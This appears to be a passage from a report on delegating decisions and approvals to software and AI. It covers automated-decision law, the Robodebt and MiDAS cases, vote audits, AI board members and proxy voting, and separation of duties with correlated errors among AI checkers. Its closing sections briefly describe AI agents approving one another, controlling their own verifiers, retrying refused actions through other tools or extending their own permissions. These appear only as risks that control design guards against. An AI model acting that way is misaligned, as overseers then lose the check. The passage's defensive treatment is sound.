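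An organisation that makes automated decisions about people must tell them about those decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The police and other law enforcement bodies may withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. This is the only situation in which human review does not depend on a request.

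EU and UK law differ less for the person affected than for the organisation. An applicant rejected by software can ask for human intervention in either place. But an organisation in the EU has to justify automating the decision at all, and may have to keep staff to make the decision if it cannot.

None of these safeguards apply if a person was meaningfully involved. The Act leaves that term undefined, but anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's behaviour or characteristics. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, goes further in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It expects the reviewer to:

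- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant facts.

The ICO expects this for every decision, so an organisation that checks only a sample of cases has not involved a person in the others. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. A manager who reviews clocking-in records and then decides to warn an employee about lateness has made a human decision. Software that predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, with nobody reviewing it, makes an automated decision.

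Many organisations appear to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers and Partners. Inside Privacy reports that many of the employers had described their tools as decision support. Thirty employers are not enough to show how common the mistake is, but it is easy to make when a recruiter sees only the candidates the software has let through.

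The draft also narrows the meaning of "decision". Like Kalev and Vranjanin, the ICO excludes software that only applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards to accept. It does count a program's assessment of a prospective tenant, based on past behaviour and landlords' ratings, as a decision. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

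The European Commission has also proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between the member states left that change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 remains the law.

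### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, including many that never make a decision alone. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems. These include tools for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the focus on suppliers, because the bias also comes from the setting in which people use a system.

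Article 14 does not give anyone a right to a human decision. A lender could meet its requirements with a reviewer who can override the software but never does. The article comes closest to reserving a decision for people when it covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

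These duties do not yet apply. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given include delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will check compliance.

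A high-risk system already in use on the starting date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone might therefore never have to comply with Article 14 for that tool. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The United States

The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. People can challenge a government decision if they did not receive due process, and federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, whether or not the decision was automated.

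State laws vary on whether a human must make a decision. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, so a health insurer cannot leave that refusal to software. An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 requires employers to disclose their use of AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and prohibits uses that discriminate, but it does not require a human to make those decisions.

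California's privacy regulations are closer to Article 22. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use software to replace or substantially replace human judgement in important decisions about work, housing, credit, education or healthcare will generally have to let people opt out. In many cases they can instead offer an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result.

### Robodebt

Australia pays many welfare benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as their income for every fortnight.

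That calculation works only for people with steady earnings. A student might claim benefits for half the year, correctly reporting no income, then stop claiming and take a job.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Claims benefits? | Yes | No |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,600 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$800 | A$800 |

Her annual income of A$20,800 averages A$800 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$800 in every fortnight she claimed benefits. The government demands some of the benefits back. To clear her name, she has to find payslips, perhaps from several years earlier.

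The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million of it. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. In July 2023 a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

A human decider would not have prevented the harm if they had followed the same rule. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly earnings, which an annual average does not show. An official who manually divided annual earnings by 26 would have produced the same unlawful debt, and officials had sometimes used averages before the scheme began.

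Removing people still made the damage much worse. Staff had investigated about 20,000 cases a year, often by asking employers for payslips. The automated system began handling about that many a week and left accused people to find the evidence themselves. The slow human process had therefore limited the number of mistakes and corrected some of them, mainly because officials gathered facts before deciding.

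People also noticed the problem but could not stop it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, and a compliance officer later warned senior managers, but the scheme continued. An extra employee who approved each debt but had no authority to reject the method would only have rubber-stamped the debts. An independent legal review with the power to block the launch would have addressed the cause.

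Robodebt also exposes a weakness in the idea that software makes no decision when it only applies a rule people have set. Dividing by 26 is such a rule, so a government could use the ICO's card example to argue that a similar scheme fell outside the safeguards. However, the same draft lists decisions about benefits and financial charges among those with legal effects. The better view is that the exclusion should cover only rules whose facts are not in doubt, such as which country issued a card, and not a scheme like Robodebt, whose software inferred a fact it did not have.

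### MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake but accused people of something more serious. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched for people who had claimed unemployment benefits while working. It compared claims with the wages employers reported each quarter, and could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. Someone who lost a job mid-quarter could therefore seem to have worked while claiming.

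The system then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked among other things whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the person had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment, on top of the repayment. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

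The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It divided them according to whether staff had taken part:

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The review gives unusually direct evidence on whether human involvement reduces errors. Fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff were involved, though this was not an experiment, and staff may have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud. Nearly half of the findings involving staff were still wrong. In total, fraud findings against about 44,000 people could not be justified.

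A human decider would probably have prevented more of the harm in Michigan than in Australia, provided that the person applied the law properly. Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered message is not evidence that someone lied. An official who had to explain in each case how the claimant had knowingly deceived the state would often have been unable to do so. The agency's staff evidently did not have to meet that standard every time. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

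The main safeguard in both Article 22 and the UK Act is human intervention on request, which would not have been enough. Many claimants learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, so they could not have asked anyone to review their case before then.

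## Voting in elections, boards and member organisations

Each voter chooses an option and casts a ballot in a form the organisation accepts, and then somebody counts the ballots. Software can do all three steps, but only counting has a correct answer. If 72 of a building's 120 owners vote yes to a roof charge, the total is 72 whether a person or software counts the votes.

### Why software can count

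Even an accurate count has to convince the losing side. Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a test for this in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*. Systems pass, and count as software-independent, if people could still detect any wrong result that a hidden software fault had caused. They recommended avoiding systems that fail the test.

The software may have faults, as long as evidence outside the software would expose any fault that changed the result. Rivest (2008), in a later paper of the same title, gives optical scanning as an example. Voters mark paper, a scanner counts it, and anyone who doubts the scanner can ask for a recount by hand. Some cryptographic systems also pass this test. A touchscreen that stores votes only in its own memory fails, because a recount would read the same memory.

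Votes need this outside evidence more than payments do, because ballots are usually secret. Bank customers can spot a wrong transfer on a statement, but voters usually can't look up their own ballots in the final count, and a log that linked ballots to names would end the secrecy.

Paper ballots help only if people check them. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. They set a risk limit in advance, the largest acceptable chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result.

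Suppose a town casts 100,000 ballots on a yes-or-no question, the scanner reports 60% yes, and the officials choose a risk limit of 10%. They start with a score of 1. Each yes ballot they draw multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each no ballot multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. They return each ballot to the pile before drawing the next. After y yes ballots and n no ballots, the score is

T = 1.2^y × 0.8^n.

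The audit ends when T reaches 1/0.10 = 10. After 60 yes and 39 no ballots, T is about 9.4, so the officials continue. If the next ballot is a yes, T rises to about 11.2 and they can stop.

The threshold of 10 limits the chance of missing a wrong result to 10%. If the vote had really been a tie, each draw would be equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or 0.8, which average exactly 1. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10. If yes had really lost, the chance would be lower still. The 10% applies only when the announced result is wrong, so it does not mean that one announced result in ten is wrong.

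The number of ballots to sample depends mainly on how close the vote was. Confirming an accurate 60–40 result takes about 120 ballots on average, whether the town cast 100,000 or a million. Confirming a 51–49 result takes about 11,500. The residents' association gains nothing from sampling, since it has only 120 ballots and two owners could count them all in a few minutes.

This kind of audit also depends on the paper ballots being genuine. It won't detect ballots that somebody removed or added before the draw, so people still have to guard the boxes.

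### Directors must be people

Software can count votes because people can check the count, but they can't check a choice in the same way, so company law specifies who may choose. In Delaware, the US state that charters many large companies, the board manages the company or directs its management. According to the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* (2024), every director "shall be a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or a program.

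Because directors can't be experts in everything, Delaware law protects those who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and committees. It also covers reliance on anyone else whom the company selected with reasonable care and whom the director reasonably believes to be competent on the subject, as the National Law Review's *Does California Require "Reasonable Care" In A Board's Selection Of An Expert?* (2023) explains. Unlike Australian law, Delaware law does not require directors to investigate an expert's report themselves. But a well-known Delaware decision, *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, entitles them only to "good faith, not blind reliance", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018).

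This wording fits AI awkwardly because the outside adviser it describes is a person. A cautious board would have an officer check the program's analysis and present it as the officer's own report, and the directors would still have to vote. A director who reads an AI analysis of a merger and is persuaded by it has taken advice, but one who tells the company secretary to record whatever the program recommends has handed over the judgement, even if their votes are always the same.

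### SKAI and Aiden Insight

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone further by giving a board seat to SKAI, an AI system built on a Kazakh language model. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund describes SKAI as an independent member "with voting rights". Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic and financial matters, among others.

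The government, Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder, elected SKAI to the fund's board on 26 September 2025. SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between then and the end of the year, according to the attendance table in the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The board has eight members and decides by simple majority, so SKAI's vote could decide the outcome. If the seven human members split 4–3 in favour of a bond issue, a no from SKAI would make it 4–4, and the proposal would fail unless the chair had a casting vote.

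The appointment of an AI to Samruk-Kazyna's board may not be lawful. Kazakhstan's company law, like Delaware's, allows only natural persons to be directors. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, reports that when an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund cited its own special statute, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members "elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". Ospanov, a lawyer, points out that this provision settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. His reading is better, because the fund's would also let the government elect a company to the board, which ordinary company law does not allow.

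Voting procedures also raise problems. Sixteen of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee meetings, in which members vote without gathering. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether that ballot would count towards the quorum, the minimum participation for a valid vote. Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their functions, and a court might find that an employee who signs for SKAI, or who decides which documents it receives, is doing SKAI's job. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to consider getting a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision SKAI took part in.

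A lawsuit may still be unlikely. Under the rules Ospanov describes, only a shareholder, or a director who voted against the decision or missed the meeting, can challenge it in court, and the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI.

SKAI's independence is also doubtful. Boards appoint independent directors to supervise managers without owing them anything, but SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's portfolio companies. The fund itself is inconsistent on this point. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report, counts four independent directors, all of them people. Another part of the same report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, describes SKAI as if it were an adviser, a platform that analyses decisions going back to 2008 and makes decision-making more consistent.

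International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment company in Abu Dhabi, added an AI system called Aiden Insight to its board as a non-voting observer in February 2024. According to IHC, the system attends board meetings and offers analysis during the discussion. Its tasks include assessing risks and monitoring compliance. A second version gave the board strategic recommendations at its meeting on the first-quarter 2025 results, as Middle East AI News reports in *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone*.

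Aiden's position as an observer avoids the legal problem, but it isn't necessarily less powerful than SKAI's one vote in eight, because an observer effectively controls every vote if all the directors follow its advice. A board that wants to keep its own judgement should therefore look at how often the software's advice changes directors' minds and why, and worry less about whether the software has a formal seat.

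### Shareholders may hand over their votes

Shareholders have more freedom to delegate their votes than directors, who owe the company their own judgement. A shareholder votes mainly to protect an investment and may appoint a proxy to vote on their behalf. Most people who own shares through a fund never see a ballot, because the fund's manager votes for them.

JPMorgan's asset management business oversees more than $7 trillion and votes at thousands of meetings a year, according to Private Banker International. Asset managers have long bought research and voting recommendations from proxy advisers, and two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, had about 97% of that market by 2024. In January 2026, JPMorgan announced that it would stop using proxy advisers for US companies. Its own AI tool, Proxy IQ, would instead analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, Banking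 Dive reports.

Proxy IQ makes recommendations to portfolio managers, so formally it only prepares the decision. How much the managers actually decide depends on how much time they have. If 3,000 meetings had ten items each and somebody spent five minutes on every item, the work would take 2,500 hours, more than a year for one full-time employee. JPMorgan could afford that, but a smaller firm might be tempted to approve the whole list of recommendations at once.

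In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech from early 2026, the director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investment management division noted that many managers adopt a human proxy adviser's recommendations as their default, and that overriding a default takes effort. The director questioned whether a manager who routinely follows standard recommendations has made a reasonable inquiry into what the client wants, and recommended AI agents, which could compare hundreds of company filings with a manager's stated values at almost no cost, provided that people review the output. But replacing the adviser with an agent does not solve the problem of defaults, because the manager still needs a reason to review the recommendation.

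Some managers may have no reason to vote at all. The manager of an index fund buys every company in an index and takes no view on how any of them is run. In December 2026 the SEC confirmed that the manager can agree with the client not to vote, or only to abstain, if the manager fully discloses the arrangement and the client gives informed consent (*Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*). Abstaining still helps a meeting reach its quorum. The SEC cites an estimate that about 3% of meetings would fall short if index funds neither voted nor abstained.

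The guidance also covers two ways of voting by formula, which Almazora (2026) describes in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*. In mirror voting, the fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. In pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or choose from a menu of policies, and the fund divides its votes accordingly.

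Mirror voting can change a result, even though it looks neutral. Suppose a company has 100 shares, an index fund holds 20 of them, and a merger needs the support of more than half of all shares. Of the other 80 shares, 45 vote for the merger, 15 vote against and 20 don't vote. Without the fund's votes, the merger fails with 45. If the fund mirrors the three-to-one split, it adds 15 votes in favour and five against, and the merger passes with 60, although nobody at the fund formed an opinion about it.

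Investors seem to want a say in how their funds vote, but not through mirror voting. Almazora reports that Vanguard's pass-through voting programme grew from 82,000 participants to 507,000 in a year. Weighted by assets, 38% of the choices were for siding with the company's board, 28% for the fund's own policy and 1% for mirror voting.

### Standing instructions

People who own shares directly cast about 30% of their votes, while institutions cast 77%. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) describes a remedy that companies such as Exxon Mobil, Goldman Sachs and Tesla have cleared with the SEC's staff. A shareholder signs up once, and from then on the company votes their shares as its board recommends. In Goldman's version, the shareholder can still change a particular vote or leave the programme.

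These programmes don't need AI, but they show how casting votes automatically can affect a result. In 2025 about a third of the votes cast at Goldman opposed $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. Roughly 50% of all shares were therefore voted in favour and 25% against. If all the absent shareholders' votes had been cast automatically with the board, the opposition would have dropped from 33% of the vote to 25% without anyone changing their mind. The effect would be smaller in practice because only some absent shareholders would enrol.

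James McRitchie, an activist investor, called the design "blatantly one-sided" and proposed letting shareholders set instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. The SEC's staff replied in October 2026 that companies don't have to offer alternatives. With some conditions, however, a programme may let shareholders follow the recommendations of a third party, which could presumably be an AI service.

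Blockchain-based organisations typically give votes to people who hold a digital token, and many let holders delegate those votes to any account. An AI program can already act as a delegate without special permission, because the voting software checks the account's cryptographic signature, which does not show whether a person or a program controls the account. Withdrawing the delegation can be harder than granting it. In one common design, the software records each delegate's voting power when voting opens, so a holder who then objects to how the delegate intends to vote cannot take the votes back for that proposal.

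### Should an AI delegate vote for you?

An investor with shares in 40 companies might face 400 questions a year, and each of their votes has almost no effect on the result. Not voting is sensible for that investor, but if everyone does it, management faces less pressure from shareholders. A fixed rule can't express priorities like the ones McRitchie has in mind, because somebody has to read each proposal and judge whether it protects the climate. A language model can do that cheaply. For most small shareholders, the alternative is no vote or an automatic vote for the board, and an agent that has at least asked what they care about may represent them better than either.

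An agent told to "vote against any pay rise above 10%" has almost nothing to judge, but most useful instructions require more judgement. Suppose an investor wants climate protection and lower executive pay, and a company proposes a large bonus for cutting emissions. The two priorities conflict, and the investor has never ranked them. The agent should ask the investor or abstain, because voting would mean ranking the priorities on the investor's behalf.

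People also change their minds when they hear from each other. An agent that works from an owner's past opinions cannot predict that a neighbour with a leaking ceiling would have changed the owner's mind at the meeting.

Delegates that share a model may make the same mistakes. Suppose software predicts how each of the 120 owners would vote on the roof, and the true split is 66–54 in favour. If it misclassifies seven supporters as opponents, perhaps because all seven have complained about charges before, it reports 59–61 and the proposal fails, even though 113 of the 120 predictions (94%) were correct. Mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out, but there is no particular reason to expect them to balance when the same model makes every prediction from the same kind of evidence.

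The company that supplies the agents, or an attacker, could also change results deliberately. If one provider's agents cast 40% of all votes and a tenth of those switch from yes to no, 4% of the total moves and the gap changes by eight points, turning a 53–47 win into a 49–51 defeat. The dominance of two firms in proxy advice shows how quickly such a market can concentrate, and replacing them with AI would not help much if most managers ended up using the same few models.

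In public elections, the secret ballot protects people from bribes and threats partly because they cannot prove how they voted. An AI delegate would need access to the voter's choice, and its records could be used as proof. This is a strong reason for citizens to choose and cast their votes themselves, separate from the argument that a personal power cannot pass to somebody else. It hardly matters for shareholders, since large funds publish their votes anyway.

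### The vote on the roof

The association is more like an election than a stock market, because the owners live with the result and with each other. Each owner should decide for themselves how to vote on a $1,500 charge. Software can help them prepare, and an owner who will be away can leave a precise instruction such as "yes, if the charge is no more than $1,500". If the amount rises to $1,700 at the meeting, that instruction no longer authorises a yes vote.

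Owners who don't respond are harder to deal with because the meeting may need them for its quorum. The association could let them register in advance as present but abstaining, much as the SEC allows for index funds. It shouldn't let the property manager's software vote for them, even if the software predicts their views well, because the manager proposed the work. A standing instruction is less troubling for routine business such as approving the minutes, as long as the owner chose it and gets a reminder before each meeting.

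If the ballots are secret, the association should keep them on paper so that two owners from opposite sides of the argument can check the software's count by hand.

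## Approvals and the separation of duties

A board that approves a roofer's bid, unlike an owner casting a vote, is meant to catch mistakes or fraud before the association pays. It can do this only if it forms its own view of the bid, can refuse it, and must answer to the owners for accepting it. If the property manager picks the board members, or they see only the manager's summary, their approval adds little protection.

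### A purchase in five steps

Banks call the basic arrangement maker-checker: whoever enters a transaction cannot also release it. A careful association would buy its roof like this:

1. **Request.** The property manager proposes a roofer and explains the choice.
2. **Check.** Two owners compare the bid with the others and confirm the roofer's licence and insurance.
3. **Approve.** The board accepts or refuses the bid and records who agreed.
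4. **Pay.** The treasurer matches each invoice to the contract and the finished work, then sends the money.
5. **Reconcile.** An owner who has no access to the account compares the bank statement with the invoices and approvals.

Each division guards against a particular fraud. A manager who could both request and approve might hire a roofing company that doesn't exist, and a treasurer who reconciled the account could hide a transfer. With the steps divided, a thief needs an accomplice. More than one person also has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

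### What the rules require

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the best-known legal rule on internal controls. It requires a listed company's annual report to state that management is responsible for controls over financial reporting and to assess how well they worked, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. Management must name the framework it used, as Core2Learn's *Disclosure of Internal Controls* explains. Most companies use the one published by COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations.

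None of this obliges a person to approve each purchase. Another US provision, quoted by JD Supra, calls for controls that ensure transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A spending policy is a general authorisation, so software that pays invoices within the policy can comply. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists matching supplier invoices to purchase orders among the tasks companies can automate. COSO still considers segregation of duties necessary, and tells companies to treat generative AI output as a claim that needs validation. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes the approach as setting the amount of human review and approval according to the risk of each use.

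In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting more companies from the auditor's opinion on these controls, while keeping management's own assessment, as the law firm Cooley (2026) reports. The exemption would cover 80.8% of companies filing on domestic forms but only 6.5% of the market value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. The law professor George Georgiev objects that lighter rules, which Congress meant as temporary help for new companies, would become the permanent default (Georgiev (2026)). If the SEC adopts the proposal, many companies could hand approvals to AI agents without an auditor having to report on whether the controls work.

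According to a standard from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, Section 404 doesn't cover private organisations. So the residents' association has to rely on its own rules.

### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020, Citibank was responsible for passing the cosmetics company Revlon's loan payments on to its lenders. The bank meant to send $7.8 million in interest but mistakenly also repaid the $894 million principal, which was not due until 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

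Three people had approved the transaction, according to Judge Jesse Furman's trial judgment: a maker who entered it, a checker who reviewed it and a senior manager who gave final approval. To pay the interest, the maker entered the transaction in the bank's software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and tried to divert the principal to an internal account. This required changing three fields, but the maker changed only one, and the checker and senior manager also believed that one was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not show the amount, and some money was supposed to leave.

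Citibank asked for the money back the next day. Managers controlling about half of it agreed to return it, and the bank sued the others within a week, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins. Ten asset managers kept about $500 million, arguing that they had received exactly what Revlon owed them and had no reason to think a bank as sophisticated as Citibank would make such a big mistake.

In February 2021 Furman ruled for the lenders under a doctrine called discharge for value, which can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a real debt if it did not know about the mistake. An appeals court reversed the decision 3–0 in September 2022, finding that the doctrine did not apply because the debt was not due for another three years at the time of the payment, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

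The three approvals amounted to one judgement, because everyone checked the screen against the same wrong idea of how the software worked. A fourth approver with that idea would have agreed too. Citibank had received no money from Revlon for the principal, so a simple rule that held any payment larger than the borrower had funded would have flagged the transfer and might have stopped it, even if nobody understood the three fields.

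### How often two checkers miss the same error

The value of a second checker depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose each checker misses a share p of all errors. If their misses are independent, both miss a share p². If the misses have correlation r, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the two always fail together, the share becomes

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The added term is the covariance of the two misses, which measures how much they tend to occur together. With p = 10%, the results for a thousand faulty invoices would be as follows.

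| Correlation r | Share both miss | Faulty invoices that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

At Citibank the correlation was, for that one transaction, as good as 1.

COSO suggests cross-checking AI output across "independent models". Two studies indicate where real models fall in this table. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.46 on a mixture of familiar tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. At those levels, two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss between 4.4% and 5.1%. The second checker is useful because it roughly halves the misses, but independent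 checkers would cut them by nine tenths.

Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

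Adding many checkers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli used the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)r) to estimate how many independent votes a panel of k AI judges is worth, where r is the correlation between judges. For nine judges and r = 0.39, the result is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Human annotators also share blind spots, and the same formula gave them between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The comparison somewhat favors people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

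Panels often decide by majority, which can discard a correct answer that only a few members gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. An approval process can make better use of a lone dissenter by letting any objection stop a payment until a person has looked at it. This causes more false alarms, since each extra checker can raise mistaken objections.

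### Does a different model help?

The evidence is mixed on whether using a checker from another company helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of them. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%, which still left more than two in five errors undetected. But two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

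*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether models from different families share fewer errors, using readings of the models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a buyer who chooses a checker only by its maker ignores most of what matters, above all the checker's accuracy.

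Claude and Gemini can look independent in one study and similar in another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude model and those of a Gemini model, whereas human forecasters typically show between 0.1 and 0.3. The studies used different tasks and measures, and neither used invoices, so an organisation should plant known errors in its own paperwork and count how many both checkers miss.

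Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Both checkers judge a claim and its opposite, such as "this invoice matches the contract" and "this invoice differs from the contract". If both accept both statements, they must have shared an error. Passing the test doesn't rule out a shared error, because both checkers could accept the false statement and reject the true one.

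### What makes a checker independent

Separate software is not enough if both checkers start from the same bad information. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that shared one table of status codes, so they could never disagree about a code. When the table was wrong, both checks were wrong in the same way. The errors came to light only when the checks later went back to the original source's description of its data. Two AI checkers that both read the manager's summary of a roofer's insurance have the same weakness, so one of them should ask the insurer.

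Control over the checker matters as well. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents able to approve one another can turn a formal separation of duties into self-approval. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), on software written by agents, proposes that the agent doing the work should not be able to start, configure or shut down its verifier, or see the verifier's tests in advance. The verifier should report faults but not fix them, since fixing them would make it a second maker with a stake in the work. A person still decides whether to release the software. For the association, this means the property manager should not choose or set up the board's checking software.

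### Leaving people the exceptions

Much of what approvers see is routine, and a manager who has to click through 200 ordinary requests may have little attention left for an odd one. One argument for automating approvals within policy is therefore that people would judge the remaining requests better. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a design similar to the delegation envelope, in which fixed rules outside the AI model determine whether an agent may act, must ask or is refused, and the system records the proposal and the result. A refused agent may not try again through another tool or agent.

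Fixed rules have an advantage over a second model here because they give an objective answer, which is why *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks them above an AI judge. The missing Revlon money was the kind of fact a rule can test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human checks for high-consequence purchases but says they make a system slower and harder to expand. It also suggests a cooling-off period before transactions become final, so that people have time to intervene without having to approve everything first.

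A purchase can be allowed but wrong, as with the holiday flights in Wagman's example. *RAILS* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part qualifies and releases the payment. How far approvals can be automated depends on how much of the judgement is already written into the policy, which varies a great deal.

Expense claims are a good candidate for automated approval. Software can check a $45 train fare against the receipt, the date and the limit. It can also compare claims across employees, so it may detect two colleagues claiming for the same dinner when their separate managers would not. A wrong payment is small, and the employer can usually recover it. People can review the exceptions and a random sample of the rest. The random sample also guards against employees who learn to keep false claims just inside the rules.

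Access rights need more caution than expenses such as train fares, because a wrongly approved right may undo the separation of duties that protects every later payment. Software is good at spotting when an employee who can already add suppliers asks for the power to pay them, especially if the two requests come years apart. It can also grant standard rights to new staff and remove them when people leave. But a person should approve any right that gives someone control of two steps in a transaction, and any new power for an AI agent. No agent should be able to extend its own permissions or those of an agent that checks it.

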